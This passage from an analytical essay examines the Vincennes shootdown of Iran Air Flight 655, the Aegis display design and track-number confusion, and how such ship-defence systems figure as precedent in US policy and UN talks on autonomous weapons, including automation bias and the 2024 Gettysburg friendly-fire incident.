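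Crist was also harder on the crew. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced one as anti-air warfare coordinator, which removed a check on the operators' reports. The trusted officer then passed on a report that the aircraft was descending. He had not looked at the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. Crist issued an administrative censure, but Crowe recommended against it, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it in a memorandum included in U.S. Department of Defense papers. Fogarty had found no negligence by anyone. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

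Even before the report came out, Time described speculation in Washington that officials had leaked its emphasis on human error to protect Aegis, on which the Navy's carrier groups depended. Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was descending at 7,500 feet and flying at 520 miles an hour. The recordings contradicted him, so the report corrected the Navy's first account, though it also cleared the Navy's equipment.

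Saying that Aegis worked "as designed" also doesn't settle whether the design was good. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, which could show a track's position, course, speed and identity but not its altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on the smaller readouts at individual consoles, with no indication of whether it was rising or falling. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe also wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending".

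### The old track number

Another explanation for the reports of descent involves a change in the aircraft's track number. The Vincennes first assigned it 4474, while the Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

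According to Cox, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the distant aircraft, an American jet on its way to land on a carrier. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), an earlier master's thesis by an Air Force captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared the recorded ranges, altitudes and speeds with those the crew remembered. It also concluded that people had confused two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed. The thesis relied on the censored version of the report and on interviews with Rogers, who stood to benefit from this explanation.

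Fogarty wrote that no track crossover had occurred, but he found only that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. Somebody could still have asked about 4474 after that number had passed to another aircraft.

His own timeline gives the theory some support. At about 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, and the system showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The speed is very close to the 445 to 450 knots that crew members later gave for Flight 655, but the altitude is well above the 7,000 or 8,000 feet that several of them remembered. The number also disappeared from the system forty seconds later, before the reports of descent that Fogarty dated to 06:53:45 and after. A question about 4474 at 06:52 could have given the crew the idea of a fast, descending aircraft, and some operators did remember a descent that early, but it could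 not have supplied the figures for the final reports. The tactical information coordinator, who made those reports, also remembered the change to 4131.

The theory is therefore a plausible account of part of the error. The missing data from Rogers's console might have settled it.

### The argument that the design set the crew up to fail

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) traces the accident to the 1970s, when the contractor RCA was developing Aegis. Ding argues that military software becomes more dangerous under the waterfall model, in which developers fix the requirements early and hear from users only near the end, when the basic design is too expensive to change. Sailors then get confusing displays, and investigators blame them for the mistakes that follow.

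The main witness is Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis during the Vietnam War. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and remembers screaming at his boss about it. Without that indicator, operators had to compare altitude readings from different times, either in their heads or on paper. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of a single meeting of a few hours.

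Ding also cites a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had done their interviews beforehand, so they were not looking for faults that would explain the accident. They found that the Navy had tested Aegis under unrealistic conditions, in which crews could often predict the timing and direction of mock attacks. Ding also argues that Aegis should have alerted operators when a track number changed, and points out that the official report on the Vincennes never mentions RCA.

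Fogarty's and Crowe's requests for better displays support Ding's view that the design contributed to the shootdown. The evidence that the waterfall model was to blame is weaker. Jaffe, who had combat experience at sea, raised the problem during development, and his own employer turned him down. Earlier consultation with sailors might have given his case more weight, but the people who could have adopted his idea had already heard it. The auditors' criticisms, as Ding reports them, concern the realism of the tests, not the altitude display.

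The calculation was not very hard on this occasion either. The altitude on the consoles rose from about 7,000 feet to more than 12,000 in under three minutes, and several people on the Vincennes read it correctly. Ding accepts that human error played a part, but argues that even an experienced crew could have struggled with Aegis data in combat. The crew of the Sides saw that the aircraft was climbing, though they were not in a gunfight at the time.

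A better display would probably have prevented or exposed the false reports of descent, and a gate that followed the track would have removed the main source of the F-14 label. Neither would have changed the standing order to treat aircraft from Iran as enemies, or Rogers's decision to pursue the boats. If Crowe was right that the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft much as it treated the supposed F-14, the airliner might still have been in danger.

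## What the cases show as precedent and as warning

The argument from precedent is that because navies have long had weapons that select and engage targets without a person ordering each shot, such weapons are acceptable, or at least need no new rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asserts only the factual part. In April 2026 it wrote, "Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems are not new", and called autonomy in lethal weapons "a half-century-old reality". Besides Aegis and Phalanx, it lists the Army's Patriot missile system and Harpy-type munitions, which circle over an area until they find a radar to attack.

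The claim is accurate about what the equipment can do, but it is little guide to how crews have used it. Captain Galluch spent months in the Gulf with no weapons doctrine active. The best-known Aegis shootdown, by the USS Vincennes, was not automatic, and the evidence that the Jarrett's gun fired automatically at the Missouri comes from later retellings. The public record provides much stronger precedent for owning such weapons than for using them in their automatic settings.

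ARI also argues against the permissive conclusion. It says the older systems follow if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why they fired, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a machine-learning system will behave in conditions unlike its training data. It therefore wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. Phalanx needs that exclusion because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. A gun that would normally open fire at 2 kilometres would have to wait until the missile was 500 metres away.

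Old and new software do differ, but ARI makes the old kind sound easier to manage than it is. Some of the operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand how their own doctrine statements would interact. A crew that misjudges a rule gets little help from being able to trace it after an accident.

### Why a ship's defences are a weak precedent

Aegis and Phalanx defend a crewed ship, their automatic settings exist mainly to stop missiles, engagements are short, and sailors sit beside the controls. Each of these facts removes a risk that would remain with a weapon that searches a wide area for people to attack. Hardly any civilian object flies as low and as fast as a sea-skimming missile, so a simple rule based on speed and height can identify one. No comparable measurement separates a soldier from a farmer, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is trying to surrender. Sailors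 can also see a bad engagement and stop it by turning the firing key. A weapon operating far from its operators could repeat the same mistake several times before anyone knew.

This reply is stronger for Phalanx than for Aegis, because an Auto-Special rule for aircraft would have to separate fighters from airliners.

The Pentagon makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Aegis under Auto-Special meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives that review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the targets are equipment and not people. These weapons must still be tested and allow "appropriate levels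 of human judgment over the use of force".

US policy thus accepts the factual premise of the argument from precedent but rejects its broad conclusion, since it exempts ship defence from the review that most other autonomous weapons must go through. But the 2023 version also extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. These vehicles and vessels have no crew to protect and nobody aboard to turn a key, so two of the reasons for treating ship defence as a special case do not apply to them.

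### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) tried to settle the elements of a possible agreement. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon still counts if a person has set its target parameters, as officers do when they write an Auto-Special statement. It also left room to exclude some types of system later.

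Some governments wanted to protect existing defences from this wording. At the start of the last session, on 31 August 2026, Czechia warned against a description that would automatically cover air and missile defence systems working under strict time limits. India wanted the description to cover only systems "designed to" perform the listed functions. According to the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called that change a loophole and Mexico objected that it would leave out many weapons. The next day, according to the transcript, China argued from precedent. Its delegate said that weapons that wait passively for a target have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. The delegate argued that a text that made this lack of advance knowledge a condition would therefore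 cover many weapons that China does not regard as autonomous.

On 4 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understanding on which the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. He also distinguished attacks on a class of targets, within which the system itself picks what to attack, from attacks on a specific group that the attackers have chosen. The description covers only the first kind. Norway's delegate had earlier given one particular convoy of tanks moving down a road as an example of a specific group.

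On this reading, a defensive purpose does not exempt Aegis or Phalanx. The group's description of an autonomous weapon would cover an Auto-Special rule against low, fast objects in one sector, as well as a Phalanx left in automatic. It would probably not cover the Vincennes shootdown, the accident that campaigners most often connect with Aegis, because Captain Rogers ordered fire at one particular track that people had chosen as the target.

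Being covered would not make a weapon illegal. The December draft asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to ensure that operators could deactivate the weapon in time. A ship with a narrow doctrine statement and a firing key could meet most of those conditions. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a binding treaty, would allow such systems. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, because these are unlikely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes.

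The ICRC's proposal supports the view that ship defence is a weak precedent for weapons that target people. But the proposal would work better when the targets are missiles than when they are aircraft, because the weapon or its crew would still have to tell a fighter from an airliner.

The group adopted its report by consensus later on 4 September, and the chair presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. At the conference in November, Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). The 128 countries will continue talks until 2028, so the group's description of an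 autonomous weapon is not binding.

### The worry that air defence has made weak control look normal

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts accept that these weapons are a precedent and think it is a bad one. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, they argue that states have, through decades of practice, settled what counts as an acceptable human role without openly debating it. As engineers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. They now have little to do until something goes wrong, and then the task is suddenly very hard. Several of the short-range systems in their catalogue can detect and engage a target in about six seconds, and Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time.

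They want international law to require that people who operate such weapons understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output. The Vincennes crew would have failed the first requirement, because the identification supervisor did not allow for how the IFF range gate worked.

The other cases include Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran in 2020. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach his superiors. The case is good evidence of how little a person in that position can do, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because an operator seeking permission was evidently making a decision himself.

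Defenders of these systems argue that people exercise control before the shot, when they write, test and activate the doctrine. Requiring a person to approve every shot at a missile seconds away would mostly add delay, and 37 sailors died on the USS Stark while its Phalanx gun was in stand-by. Bode and Watts acknowledge that air defences operate within set limits, but they consider control at the moment of use decisive.

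The defenders have the better argument about missiles in their last few seconds of flight, when decisions made in advance are almost the only control available. Their argument is weaker for aircraft such as Flight 655, which was on the Vincennes's radar for about seven minutes, long enough for somebody to check its altitude several times.

Bode and Watts show that operators have a small role in air defence more convincingly than they show that this has lowered standards for other weapons. The Pentagon's extension of its waiver to uncrewed vessels is some evidence that it has. Turkey provided more at the September session, where it recorded its understanding that the group's text allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person has authorised beforehand, and does not require constant direct human control.

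### Did the Vincennes crew trust the computer too much?

The political scientist P. W. Singer gave an influential account of the Vincennes shootdown as a warning about computers in *Wired for War* (2009) and in articles from the same period. Singer writes that Aegis marked the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14. He says the crew trusted the computer over hard data showing that the plane was not a fighter, and that none of the eighteen sailors and officers in the command crew challenged it. He adds that the Navy had so much confidence in Aegis that the ship could fire without a more senior officer's approval.

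The recordings and Fogarty's investigation contradict most of Singer's account. The crew, not the computer, applied the F-14 label, one officer called out "possible COMAIR", and Rogers had Admiral Less's agreement to fire. The main problem is that Singer treats the hard data and the computer as rival sources. Aegis had the correct altitude, speed and civil IFF code, so the crew would have had better information if they had trusted the computer more.

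Singer is more convincing when he points out that the Navy wanted Aegis for fighting Soviet bombers over the open ocean, not for sorting traffic beneath a civil airway. That is a criticism of the design and of where the Navy sent the ship. Singer agrees that people authorised the shot, so even his account does not support listing the shootdown as an autonomous weapon's error.

Automation bias is narrower than general trust in computers. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms, failing to act because the automation gave no alert and following the automation when it is wrong. To find the second form in an accident, an investigator would have to show that an automated output was wrong, that people relied on it, and that they had better evidence available.

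The IFF readout is the best evidence for it on the Vincennes. The identification supervisor relied on a military code that did not come from Flight 655, while the main Aegis computer held the correct civil one. This case at least partly meets all three conditions.

Over-reliance on one instrument fairly describes how the F-14 label began, but it does not explain why the label remained for four minutes while the altitude reading kept rising. The display showed a reply from inside a range gate that the operator had failed to move. It did not identify an F-14 or recommend an attack. The supervisor also checked the airline timetable, so he did not accept the reading passively. People then repeated the error to one another aloud, and nobody has established an automated source for the false reports of descent.

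The captain of the frigate Sides may have shown a different kind of over-trust. If Cox is right about why he kept quiet, the reputation of Aegis was part of the reason he didn't voice a correct judgement. That is close to automation bias, although he was relying on the Vincennes's crew as well as on its radar.

Kahn and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Singer's, treating the shootdown as a case of bias against the automation. They are right that the crew failed to use correct data, but it is less clear that the crew distrusted the system. Neither the coordinator who gave the false reports of descent nor the senior officer who repeated one is on record as doubting Aegis. Kahn and colleagues cite a training manual to show that the Navy taught scepticism, but it appeared three years after the shootdown. Bode and Watts mention the same reading, which they call "under-trust",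 but prefer to blame the difficulty of the work that people and machines were doing together. The crew's expectations and inattention fit the evidence better than bias for or against the automation.

The Yūgiri is no better an example of automation bias. The reported finding is that an officer gave the order to fire too soon, with no mention of computer output that misled him. Automation bias might explain his order if he assumed, as some Japanese officials did afterwards, that the gun's programming would keep it from hitting the aircraft. However, no published evidence shows that he did.

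### Patriot, a better example

Kahn and colleagues' comparison with the Army's Patriot is more useful as a warning about automation bias. Patriot has much the same range of settings as Aegis, from manual identification to automatic fire, but the Army managed it differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to deal with a ballistic missile. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot had also come out of the 1991 Gulf War with a reputation for success.

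During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator approved the engagement of a track the system had misidentified. A Defense Science Board review in 2005 blamed a series of human and machine failures, including Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy, so automation bias was one cause among several.

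Telling operators to trust automation less would have helped in the Army's Patriot accidents, where the operators needed to question the label the system had given its target. It might have done nothing on the Navy's Vincennes, where the crew needed to check each other's reports against the Aegis data.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet came from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was escorting. Both airmen ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed. The strike group had been under threat from Houthi drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the American jets for incoming anti-ship missiles.

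The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost situational awareness, and the team in the combat information centre was unable to help him regain it. The investigation also found that the Gettysburg had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group, which contributed to the misidentification.

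As on the Vincennes, the captain decided to fire, so the accident is not an example of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. But it weakens the idea that the Vincennes disaster was mainly a problem of 1980s displays, because after thirty-six years of changes to Aegis, another crew that expected an attack misidentified an aircraft, this time one from its own carrier. The Navy's findings support an account of sailors failing to correct one another more than one of sailors obeying a computer. The investigators cited a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for pressing an objection until somebody deals with it. On the Vincennes, too, nobody followed up the "possible COMAIR" call.
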